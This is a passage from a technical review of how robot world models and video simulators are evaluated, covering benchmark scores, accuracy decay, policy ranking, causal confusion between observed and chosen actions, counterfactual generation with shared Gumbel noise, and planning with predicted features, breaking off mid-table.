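1. **Physical state** measures whether each attempt ends the right way. GPT-5.5 looks at the real picture at the end of the attempt and writes short statements about it, such as that the banana is on the table. It then checks whether each statement is true of the predicted picture.
2. **Spatial alignment** measures whether the arms and objects are in the right place throughout. A program matches their visual features between the real and predicted frames. A match within 30 pixels can get full marks, and one 150 or more pixels away gets none.
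3. **Local fidelity** compares how the arms and objects look and ignores the background.
4. **Multi-view coherence** checks the position of the arms from three cameras, for models that predict all three views.

To check the scores, 119 people compared 128 pairs of predictions with the recordings. They preferred the prediction with the higher score 88% to 93% of the time, depending on which score was used.

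GPT-5.5 also accepted all of its own statements when it judged the real pictures they described, but this only shows that it isn't too strict. Another test suggests it is too lenient. Duan and colleagues took 40 attempts that changed something in the scene and replaced the final picture with one from before the change. This made the new statement false, so the physical score should have fallen to zero. It fell by only 68% on average, which suggests GPT-5.5 accepted roughly a third of the false statements.

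A physical score of 60 also doesn't mean the model got 60% of the attempts right. The statements cover objects the robot didn't touch, so even a video frozen on its first frame would earn some points.

### A missed grasp shown as a success

In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up. A viewer who hadn't seen the recording of the real robot would have no reason to doubt the prediction.

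This mistake affects the four scores differently. The physical score falls because a statement that the fruit is on the table would be false of the predicted picture. Spatial alignment falls only partly, because only the fruit, not the arm, is in the wrong place. Multi-view coherence could still be perfect, since it covers only the arms.

The mistake can also make later predictions wrong. After a miss, the operator might open the gripper, move it back and try again. But in the predicted scene the gripper is already holding the fruit, so opening it would drop the fruit. The remaining commands would no longer suit the scene, and the model would get the rest of the episode wrong even if it predicted the effect of each command perfectly.

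Other episodes confirm that the scores measure different things. In one drawer episode, the prediction scored 80.8 for alignment around the end of an attempt but zero for physical state, because it showed the drawer open when the real robot had closed it. In a towel episode, the prediction correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel and scored 100 for physical state, but the arm and towel were so far out of place that it scored only 9.7 for alignment.

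### Results for the AgiBot robot

The table gives the results for the 100 episodes in which a person controlled the AgiBot. Each cell shows the score for the first 30 seconds, then for the full two minutes. The last column averages the other three.

| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Local fidelity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 67.6 → 56.2 | 73.9 → 63.3 |
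| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 38.0 → 25.5 | 49.2 → 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 40.5 → 23.5 | 49.6 → 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 44.4 → 25.2 | 50.6 → 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 41.4 → 21.1 | 54.0 → 26.6 |

GE-Sim 2.0 is clearly the best. On full episodes, it scores 73.5 for alignment and 60.3 for physical state. Duan and colleagues conclude that following the arm's path and predicting the outcome are separate problems, but the gap is weak evidence for this because the scores use different scales.

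Comparing arms and objects on the same scale is more convincing. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for aligning the arms and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 for arms and 29.1 for objects. Every model did better on arms than on objects, with every robot and with human hands. Small objects may be harder for the program to match, which could explain part of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked points on simulated grasps.

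The model with the best alignment score doesn't always have the best physical score. On full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 scored higher than GE-Sim on physical state (62.9 to 49.4) but lower on alignment (34.6 to 59.8). Cosmos 3 scored only 16.0 for local fidelity in these episodes, so untouched objects may account for some of its physical score.

### How accuracy decays

Every model's average score was lower over the full episodes than over the first 30 seconds. The scores for DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 fell by about half, while GE-Sim's fell by about a seventh.

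These figures understate the decay because the full episode includes the first 30 seconds. DreamDojo's alignment averaged 54.0 over the first 30 seconds and 18.1 over the whole episode, which lasts about 119 seconds. If x is the average for the remaining 89 seconds, then

(30 × 54.0 + 89x) / 119 = 18.1

which gives x ≈ 6. After the first half-minute, DreamDojo's arms and objects were almost never where they should have been. The same calculation gives about 11 for Cosmos 3 and 71 for GE-Sim.

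The models generate video in short pieces, and errors carry over from one piece to the next. DreamDojo generates 12 frames per piece and Cosmos 3 generates 16, and both receive only one earlier frame. GE-Sim generates 25 and receives four earlier frames, spread out over time.

Neither memory nor size fully explains the differences between the models. Ctrl-World receives six earlier frames, but its alignment fell by almost half, more than that of IRASim, which receives only one. IRASim is also the smallest of the five models, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cosmos 3, the largest with 16 billion, was ahead for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds. The model that does best in a short test can therefore be the wrong choice for a long prediction.

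Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GigaWorld-1* from many more predictions. They chained 324,000 generated segments into episodes of 20 to 30 segments each, and people compared the episodes with real robot runs. A model's faithfulness to the actions over a long run mattered more for judging control programs than its realism over a short one.

### Do action maps explain GE-Sim's lead?

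GE-Sim receives its commands partly as maps that show each gripper's path in every camera's view. The other four models in the table receive only numbers and have to learn which part of the picture each number should affect. The maps plausibly improve alignment, and the results for human hands are consistent with this. Over the first 30 seconds, the two models that use maps of the hand scored 57.2 and 47.5 for alignment, compared with 33.7 for Cosmos 3.

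However, Duan and colleagues say that their comparison can't establish the cause, because the models also differ in architecture, earlier training, memory and the robots in their training data. GE-Sim had trained on the AgiBot G1, which resembles the G2, and its lead over the next best model shrank from about 20 points on the G2 to about 7 on YAM. Training on similar robots can't be the whole explanation, though, since DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 had also trained on AgiBot data.

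More controlled evidence is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tasks, maps did no better than simply adding the numbers. In *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026), a model that receives a drawing of the robot's skeleton had the best image similarity of the eight tested (24.2 decibels of PSNR). But Kinema4D, a much larger model that also receives the robot's motion as a picture, scored 17.7, lower than the 19.1 of Ctrl-World, which receives numbers.

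There is better evidence that matching each command to the right moment helps. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) removed the link between each command and its frame from their model. Similarity to the real video fell from 23.6 to 21.2 decibels for the fixed cameras and from 19.2 to 15.7 for the camera on the robot's wrist. Removing the model's memory of earlier frames lowered similarity by only 0.5 and 0.3 decibels, although these clips lasted just ten seconds.

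### Choosing between control programs

Developers who compare robot control programs, called policies, inside a world model may only want to know which policy is best, so the predicted video doesn't always have to be accurate. In each run, the policy receives a picture and chooses commands, the world model predicts the next pictures, and the policy chooses again. A person or a judge model then decides whether the task succeeded, and the results of many runs give a predicted success rate.

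A model can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are far off. Let s be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the model shows success in a share a of the runs that would really succeed, and in a share b of those that would really fail. The predicted success rate is then

a · s + b · (1 − s) = b + (a − b) · s

If a and b are the same for every policy and a is larger than b, the predicted rate rises linearly with the real one, so the predicted ranking of the policies is always right. The table shows a pessimistic model, with a = 60% and b = 0%, and an optimistic one, with a = 95% and b = 50%.

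| Policy | Real success rate | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 48% | 86% |
| B | 60% | 36% | 77% |
| C | 40% | 24% | 68% |

Both models rank the policies perfectly, and their predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. But a company using the optimistic model to decide whether policy C is ready to use would expect it to fail about a third of the time, when it really fails 60% of the time. The optimistic model also shrinks the difference between A and B from 20 points to 9, so telling them apart takes nearly four times as many runs.

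The ranking can go wrong if b differs between policies. Suppose a fourth policy, D, succeeds half the time, and its failures are near misses that the optimistic model shows as successes 80% of the time. Its predicted rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.80 × 50% = 87.5%, which ranks it first, although it is actually worse than both A and B. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns more generally that a simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the model.

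### Three simulators compared with real robots

Guo and colleagues ran three publicly available policies on a real robot arm and inside Ctrl-World, from the same starting images. The tasks included folding a towel, closing a laptop and stacking objects. The policies followed their instructions about as often in the model as on the real arm, but they completed the task less often in the model. The model was imprecise about collisions and about objects that slide or rotate. Real policies also tend to try again after a failed attempt, and the model sometimes didn't reproduce this. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a correct ranking is modest evidence of the model's accuracy.

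Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, compared more policies by including versions saved partway through training. They trained a separate model for each task, using about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot freely. Across four tasks, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. In three tasks, the policies did slightly better in the simulator than in reality.

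Each of these scores is an average over only 20 starting positions. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 27% to 73%. The starting positions also came from the range the model had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

Wang and colleagues report that their simulator can run stably for more than ten minutes, much longer than the rapid decay in WorldOracle would suggest. This may be partly because they add a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so the model learns to work from imperfect input. But they compared its videos with real recordings for only 19 seconds, and a video can stay clear and coherent long after it stops matching reality.

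The third simulator is Google's Veo 2 video generator, further trained on robot recordings. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) at Google DeepMind tested eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with people judging the videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Each run lasted eight seconds, so the results don't show whether the ranking would stay accurate despite the decay that comes with longer videos.

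The team also simulated unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a soft toy to the first picture, change its background or introduce a new object to pick up, then built the same scenes for real. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and new objects most. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, it could be due to chance.

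A more practical use is finding dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many dangers the simulator missed or how many of its warnings were false.

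### What a high correlation can hide

A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model will pick the best policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight policies, using a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. One model, a version of Wan 2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator. The three best policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, but this model predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three. The PrimeSim model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average.

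Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) penalises mistakes like this more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. For the three above, the largest difference is 6 points for both the best policy and the 79% policy, and 3 points for the 82% policy, so the average is 5 points, or 0.05. But MMRV ignores errors in the success rates themselves, so it would be zero for both models in the table of policies A, B and C. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) captures these errors by also reporting the average error in percentage points.

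The direction of the error varies too. Ctrl-World and the Veo simulator made policies look worse than they were, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that tasks were easier for policies in both models it tested than on real robots. A developer therefore can't correct a model's predicted success rate by a fixed amount without first comparing that model with real robots.

Accuracy on individual recordings also does not show how well a model ranks policies. On full AgiBot episodes in WorldOracle, IRASim was more accurate than Ctrl-World. But *BWM* (2026) compared the models' success rates for five policies with those from a conventional simulator, and the correlation was 0.986 for Ctrl-World and only 0.658 for IRASim. The two tests used different robots and training, and five policies are few, but choosing a model for one purpose because of its score on the other would be risky.

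*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model trained to predict failures as well as successes. The model received the commands that six policies had sent in 90 real sessions each, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is one of the closest matches with real robots, but the test didn't let the policies react to the model's predictions. They had chosen their commands while looking at the real scene, so the commands can contain clues about what happened. For example, a robot that reaches down again has probably just missed. A policy running inside the model chooses its commands from predicted pictures, so they contain no such clues about the real outcome.

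## Observed actions, chosen actions and alternative futures

A predictor trained on recordings can be accurate about every recorded action and still be wrong about actions that a user chooses. In a recording, a second reach for a cup is a sign that the first grasp missed. A user might enter the same commands just to see what would happen, even if the first grasp succeeded. The predictor treats both cases alike because the commands are identical, so it may wrongly predict that the first grasp missed.

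Suppose a robot is picking up cups, half of which are full, and the camera can't see inside them. The robot's operator knows which cups are full, and always grips those hard and the empty ones softly. The table shows how often a cup would slip.

| | Full cup | Empty cup |
|---|---|---|
| Hard grip | 20% | 1% (never recorded) |
| Soft grip | 60% (never recorded) | 5% |

In the recordings, cups slip from 20% of hard grips and 5% of soft ones, so a predictor that learns these rates perfectly makes the soft grip look four times as safe. But if someone picks a grip without knowing what is in the cup, a hard grip fails 10.5% of the time (the average of 20% and 1%) and a soft one 32.5%, so the hard grip is about three times as safe. More recordings of the same operator would not correct the error, because they would show the same rates as before. *WhatIf* (2026) warns that observed and chosen actions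 can have different effects in this way when whoever chose the recorded actions knew something that the model's input leaves out.

Accuracy on recordings can mislead even when nothing is hidden. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AD-WM* that world models' errors on recorded transitions did not predict which models would work best for planning. A planner has to compare different actions from the same state, and a model with a low average error can still barely distinguish between those actions.

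### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem of hidden knowledge with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

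For predicting the expert, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, each box has a 50% chance of holding the prize. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't.

Now the model plays the game itself, without being told where the prize is. It picks a box by sampling from its prediction of the expert's choice, which gives each box a 50% chance. If it draws box 1 and then treats that choice as one of the expert's, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain of box 2 if it had drawn that instead, but whichever box it draws, it has a 50% chance of finding the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

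The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which they write as do(open 1). The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so it had the same probability q of opening box 1 in both cases, and q cancels:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½

The choice says nothing about where the prize is, so the chance of finding it is 50%.

The recordings alone can't show which calculation is right. If a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in that box, the recordings would look the same, but the player really would be certain to win. Deciding which calculation to use requires knowing whether the prize's location caused the choice or the choice caused the location.

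The first answer is also right for some questions. If a user asks what an expert finds in box 1, or has the model imagine a whole game played by an expert, the prize should be in the box the expert opens every time. The answer is wrong only when someone without the expert's knowledge chooses the box.

### How the error survives feedback

In longer games, the false evidence can outweigh the real results and keep the frog from correcting its mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

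Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. Machine 3 started with a 20% chance of being the best, and the loss should lower that to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, its estimate rises to 33%, because the expert's choice would be stronger evidence than the loss.

In one run of twenty rounds, a model that made this mistake played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. In another run it settled on a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

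### Why it matters less when the scene is visible

If the model can see where the prize is, the expert's choice adds no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that the two answers differ only slightly when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

This protection is weakest for unusual actions. Suppose the model sees a hint about the prize's location that is right 95% of the time, and the hint points to box 1. If the model treats the choice of box as an expert's, it predicts a 100% chance of the prize for either box, because an expert would ignore the hint only if it were wrong. That is close to the correct 95% for box 1 but far from the correct 5% for box 2. An oracle's users are especially likely to ask about actions that an expert would not have taken.

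In video, the picture usually shows why an operator reached left instead of right, so the error should often be small. It can still arise from anything the operator knew that the camera missed, such as an object's weight or a view from another angle. Even if the camera misses nothing, a model trained on only one action per situation may ignore the action. A program that changes the actions by a fixed rule, as in CureWM, helps with both problems because the changes don't depend on what an operator knew.

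Text is more exposed to this problem because writers rarely put everything they know on the page. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that hasn't learned who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and support it in later sentences. This could be one reason a false sentence influenced the models in Jeripity Venkata's tests less after they had given their own answer, although those answers often came from facts the models had learned.

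### Learning from one's own choices

One remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who can see the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. Ortega and colleagues show that the model then learns to treat its own past actions as interventions. A fixed set of recordings can't teach this, even if it contains every possible sequence, because nobody can tell from the recordings what the expert would have done after a different action.

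Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their real results also removes the error. In the prize game, the new training data would include the model's own choices, half of which lead to the frog. They note that the training that turns language models into assistants often includes this kind of feedback, though their own experiments used small models playing simple games. The data must include the real results, because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a model on its own text without them only reinforces its errors.

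Retraining also fixes a related error, which comes from a wrong assumption about who will act next. In another game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, and a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows. Players who choose at random and start with a diamond win only 25% of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. A predictor trained on these players correctly gives them a 25% chance of winning after a first diamond, but someone who plans to choose three diamonds will win every time.

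Douglas and colleagues had their predictor choose the moves it expected a winner to make. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because most winners in the data started with a heart. If it retrains repeatedly on its own games, the share that start with a diamond rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. An oracle therefore can't give a single answer to "what happens if I do this first?" until the user says what they will do next.

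### What would have happened instead

An accident investigator asks a counterfactual question, such as whether a robot would still have dropped a cup if it had gripped the cup harder. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the usual method for answering it, which is to infer the hidden facts from what happened, change the action, and predict again with those facts held fixed.

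The prize game shows how the three kinds of question differ.

| Question | What the answer can use | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| An expert opens box 1. What is in it? | The expert knows where the prize is | 100% |
| A player who doesn't know opens box 1. What is in it? | Nothing | 50% |
| That player found the frog in box 1. What would box 2 have held? | The frog shows that the prize was in box 2 | 100% |

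A model that answers the last question by starting a new game would give 50%, because it would place the prize at random again. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training world models, therefore labels interventions and counterfactuals separately. An intervention changes the action from a fixed starting state, but a strict counterfactual also has to start from a recorded run and keep that run's outside circumstances.

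### Sharing the noise between two texts

For a language model, the hidden facts include the random numbers used to pick each word. Someone who edits a prompt and runs the model again normally gets new random numbers, so any difference in the answer could come from the edit or from chance. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) solves this by reusing the random numbers from the first run.

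Their method, called Gumbel-max sampling, gives each possible next word a score:

score = ln(probability of the word) + g

Here g is random noise, drawn separately for each word from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The word with the highest score is chosen. With this kind of noise, each word's chance of being chosen exactly equals its probability.

Suppose the prompt is "The robot bumped the table and the cup", and the only possible next words are "wobbled", "fell" and "slid". The user then changes "the table" to "the wet table", which makes "slid" more likely.

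| Word | Noise | Probability, dry | Score, dry | Probability, wet | Score, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wobbled | 0.2 | 50% | −0.49 | 30% | −1.00 |
| fell | 1.5 | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 |
| slid | 0.4 | 20% | −1.21 | 40% | −0.52 |

With this noise, the cup falls in both versions. If the noise for "slid" had been 1.4, the cup would still have fallen from the dry table but would have slid on the wet one. It could never have changed from falling to wobbling. A new word can replace the original only if the edit raised its probability relative to the original word's. This property is called counterfactual stability.

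*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for cases where the noise was not saved. It samples random noise values that would have made the model choose each observed word, then uses them to generate the alternative text. Because many noise values fit the same sentence, the method gives a range of possible alternatives.

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method by having Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changing the name to Maeve. When the model continued from the edit with new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. When it reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story diverged partway through the one after it. Lyra ended up alone, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 edited answers from two models, reusing the noise kept the text after the edit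 closer to the original.

Comparing pairs in this way can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. When Llama 3 wrote fictional census records, men and women had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check an edit to the model itself that was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The regenerated sentences placed the museum in Rome only 54.6% of the time, and other details often changed too. In one sentence, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder changed to a pope.

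### The answer depends on how the noise works

A program can also divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, each with a length equal to the word's probability. It then draws a single random number and picks the word whose segment contains it. This method gives the same word frequencies for each prompt, but different counterfactuals. The table shows what would have happened on the wet tabletop, given that the cup fell from the dry one.

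| How the two versions share randomness | Still fell | Slid instead | Wobbled instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Same number, segments in the order wobbled, fell, slid | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Same number, segments in the order fell, wobbled, slid | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New randomness each time | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The chance that the cup would still have fallen rises from 33% to 100% when only the order of the listed words changes. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise because it avoids this problem and because, if every word's score gets independent noise from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise gives the right word frequencies. But other methods also have counterfactual stability, and Chatzi and colleagues note that whether this property is appropriate depends on the application.

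A program's own sampling method determines what it would have written. It is harder to know what a real cup would have done, because nobody can bump a dry tabletop and a wet one on the same occasion. Repeated trials can measure how often cups fall from each, but they can't show which row of the table is right. Zidan and colleagues describe the same limit for world models, since several models can fit the recorded data perfectly and still give different predictions of what would have happened. Settling the question for the cup would take more detailed knowledge of the event, such as where the cup stood and how hard the bump was.

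### Two videos with the same noise

Two sessions in an interactive world can also differ by chance, because each uses new random noise. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes saving the noise from the first video and reusing it in the second. The two videos share everything up to a chosen moment and the noise after it, so the later actions are the only inputs that differ. Nothing about the first video has to be inferred, because the model generated it.

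Differences between the videos then become easier to interpret. If a user changes how a robot pushes a cup and a picture on the far wall changes too, the model has made an error, because chance can't explain the change. The method measures such errors by running both sets of actions in a simulator and marking the parts of the frame that should differ. It penalises any change outside those parts and any wrong result inside them. The measure doesn't work when the action moves the camera, because the whole frame should then change. The paper demonstrates the idea only in a small grid world.

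This method answers questions about a video that the model generated. *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) starts from a real video instead. It turns the scene into a written description, uses a language model to infer what a hypothetical change would affect, and generates a new video from the result. The video generator still has to fill in anything missing from the description, such as how slippery the floor was.

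### Do several futures share the same physics?

A set of predictions should all describe the same world, even when there is no recorded event to explain. Suppose a planner uses a world model to predict what happens if a robot pushes a cube gently and what happens if it pushes hard. Each video may look right, but one may imply a rough table and the other a slippery one. The predicted outcomes would then differ partly because of the table, so the planner could not tell how much of the difference came from the push.

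*OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) tests for this with three videos that start from the same picture but follow different actions. A separate network reads the objects' positions from each video. A simulator then replays the actions under a range of physical settings, such as nine combinations of drag and elasticity for a cube, to find which settings best reproduce the videos. The shared-world gap is the increase in average error when all three videos must share one setting instead of each having its own.

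For example, suppose two videos have these errors:

| | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Hard push | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With separate settings, the average error is 0.04. With either shared setting it is 0.07, so the gap is 0.03.

The table gives the gaps, multiplied by 1,000, in three simulated environments. The baseline, from Xue and colleagues' *ACWM-Phys*, predicts each future separately, and He and colleagues rebuilt the other methods on the same kind of network. They describe CoCo (2026), one of these methods, as using counterfactual constraints to make a model respond more strongly to actions.

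| Method | Pushing a cube | Pushing a rope | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.5 | 13.9 | 35.0 |
| Same noise for every video | 30.5 | 16.6 | 39.8 |
| Twin Rollouts | 15.8 | 11.1 | 28.2 |
| CoCo | 14.4 | 10.2 | 26.1 |
| OneWorld | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

OneWorld reduced the average gap by 84%. Simply sharing the noise made the gap larger, probably because nothing in training ties a particular noise pattern to a particular friction. Twin Rollouts did better than the baseline, but its gap was more than four times OneWorld's.

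Ordinary tests would not have shown most of this improvement. For the cube, OneWorld's pixel error was only 2% lower than the baseline's, and the error was also 2% lower when each video had its own physical setting. The remaining error is about twenty times OneWorld's gap, so the videos match each other much more closely than they match the simulator.

OneWorld's remedy is a second network that looks at an action and its predicted result and estimates which hidden properties would explain them. It learns from groups of simulated videos that either share the same physics or only look the same at the start. Its estimates for the different videos are then combined into a score. With two videos and two equally likely levels of friction, the score is

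C = q₁(low) · q₂(low) / ½ + q₁(high) · q₂(high) / ½

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities inferred from each video. If both videos point to high friction with 90% probability, C is 1.64. If one points to high friction and the other to low, C falls to 0.36. If the second push barely moves the cube and leaves the probabilities at 50%, C is exactly 1, so an uninformative video does no harm.

He and colleagues train the video model to raise this score, then use the score to steer all three videos as the model generates them. For the cube, training alone left a gap of 6.3, and steering alone left 8.3. Steering increases the time to generate three videos by 64%.

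A small gap shows that the videos share the same physics, but they could all share the wrong friction. He and colleagues report that the shared settings stay close to the simulator's true ones. However, their data include scenes that look identical at the start but have different physics, so the first frame alone can't show which setting is right. To predict what a particular cube would do, the model would also need to see that cube move.

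## One decision task, with the future predicted in pixels, features or words

The tests so far differ in their tasks, models and measures, so they can't show whether video models are hard to control because they predict pixels. A fairer comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only the form of the prediction. Several robot studies come close to this by having a planner choose actions based on their predicted results.

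### Twelve candidate movements

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction names a cube and a picture to put it on, so there are twelve possible movements. The planner chooses among these movements about once a second. The 288 test tasks use new pictures and instructions but the same twelve movements as the training tasks, so the robot needs no new motor skills.

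The planner uses an existing model that matches videos with written descriptions. The model's encoder turns a video into features for each patch of the picture, and its readout B turns those features, or a sentence, into a single vector. The world model P predicts the features of the next three seconds. The score of a candidate movement a is

score(a) = cos( B(P(frame, a)), B(instruction, frame) )

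The cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way, which means that the predicted future fits the instruction.

P receives the commands as drawings. A program draws the robot on a black background, in the positions the commands would move it to. The drawings leave out the cubes, so P has to predict how the cubes move.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the video model DreamDojo on the same demonstrations, generated a video for each candidate, and passed each video through the same encoder and readout. They also tried a feature predictor that takes the commands as numbers, as DreamDojo does.

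| What the planner scores | How commands enter | Success, training tasks | Success, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future video | not applicable | 90% | 93% |
| Predicted features | drawings | 92% | 87% |
| Predicted features | numbers | 74% | 24% |
| DreamDojo's predicted video | numbers | 15% | 17% |
| Current frame and drawings, no prediction | drawings | 8% | 9% |

Picking a movement at random would succeed about 8% of the time. DreamDojo's videos looked plausible but didn't follow the commands, so the twelve candidates got almost the same score. On the new tasks the robot picked up the right cube 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

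The gap between 87% and 17% overstates the advantage of predicting features over pixels, because the feature predictor received its commands as drawings and DreamDojo received them as numbers. When the feature predictor also received numbers, it did only slightly better than DreamDojo on the new tasks. It still did much better on the training tasks, so numeric commands can't explain all of DreamDojo's failure. The comparison doesn't include a video model that receives drawings.

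The amount of detail in the predicted features mattered too. A version that predicted one summary vector for the whole clip, instead of features for each patch, still scored 92% on the training tasks but only 61% on the new ones.

Predicting features doesn't guarantee control either. In a second simulated scene, Li and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a version of their own model trained on real and simulated robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC also predicts features, but it takes numeric commands and a goal picture. Both models scored 16 candidates per decision. Li and colleagues' model completed all 70 trials, or 65 with a different camera, and V-JEPA 2-AC completed 25. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded whenever the target was the bowl or the green bin and failed in all other trials, which suggests that it made the same choice whatever the goal.

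### The same predictions, read in different ways

A planner can also fail because it compares good predictions with the goal poorly. *ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training V-JEPA 2-AC further on robot demonstrations, freezing it, and changing only how the planner evaluates the model's predictions. A simulated robot starts out holding an object and must put it in a basket without moving the basket or anything else on the table. At each step, the planner scores 500 possible motions by how close they bring the object to the basket and by how good the predicted result looks.

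The original method averages the difference between the predicted features and those of a goal picture over 256 patches. The objects in the way cover only about seven patches, so knocking one over hardly changes the average. Xie and colleagues trained a small network to translate the predicted features into SigLIP's space, where pictures and sentences have comparable vectors. A vision-language model, GPT-6 Luna, looks at the current picture and writes one sentence describing what the next picture should show and another describing a contrasting case. The score is

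S = v · (u − u′)

where v is the vector of the predicted result, u that of the target sentence and u′ that of the contrast.

| How the planner reads the predictions | Safe placements in 264 trials |
|---|---|
| Raw features, compared with a final goal picture | 35.6% |
| Translated features, compared with the same picture | 70.1% |
| Translated features, compared with sentences | 84.1% |
| Translated features, compared with separate goal pictures for two stages | 86.4% |

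The first two rows use the same predictor and the same goal picture, so much of the information about collisions was already in the predictions, and the original comparison hid it. The planner also needed the predictions. When it scored the current picture instead, every motion got the same score from the sentences, and none of the 264 placements was safe.

The size of the improvement depends on chance in training the small network. In a rerun with stored sentences, three versions of the network made 137, 168 and 202 safe placements with the goal picture, compared with 97 for raw features. With sentences, they made between 203 and 214. All the planners in the table were given the exact point above the basket where the robot should let go. When the system estimated that point from camera images instead, safe placements with sentences fell to 75.0%.

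When GPT-6 Luna chose the motions without a world model, 38.3% of placements were safe. Xie and colleagues asked it only to choose a motion, not to predict what each candidate motion would do, so this result doesn't show that a language model predicts collisions worse than V-JEPA 2-AC.

### Predicting the answer to a question

A model can also answer a written question about the future without predicting an image of it. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to take a picture, a list of robot actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" The model answers yes or no for the moment after the actions. To plan a push, the system adds up the probabilities of the desired answers, with a weight of 0.8 for whether the blocks touch and 0.2 for whether they get closer, and adjusts the actions to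 raise the total.

The comparison system predicts a video from the same actions, and the question-answering model then answers the same questions about the predicted frame. Both systems start from actions suggested by the same basic control program.

| Simulated task | Control program alone | With predicted video | With predicted answers |
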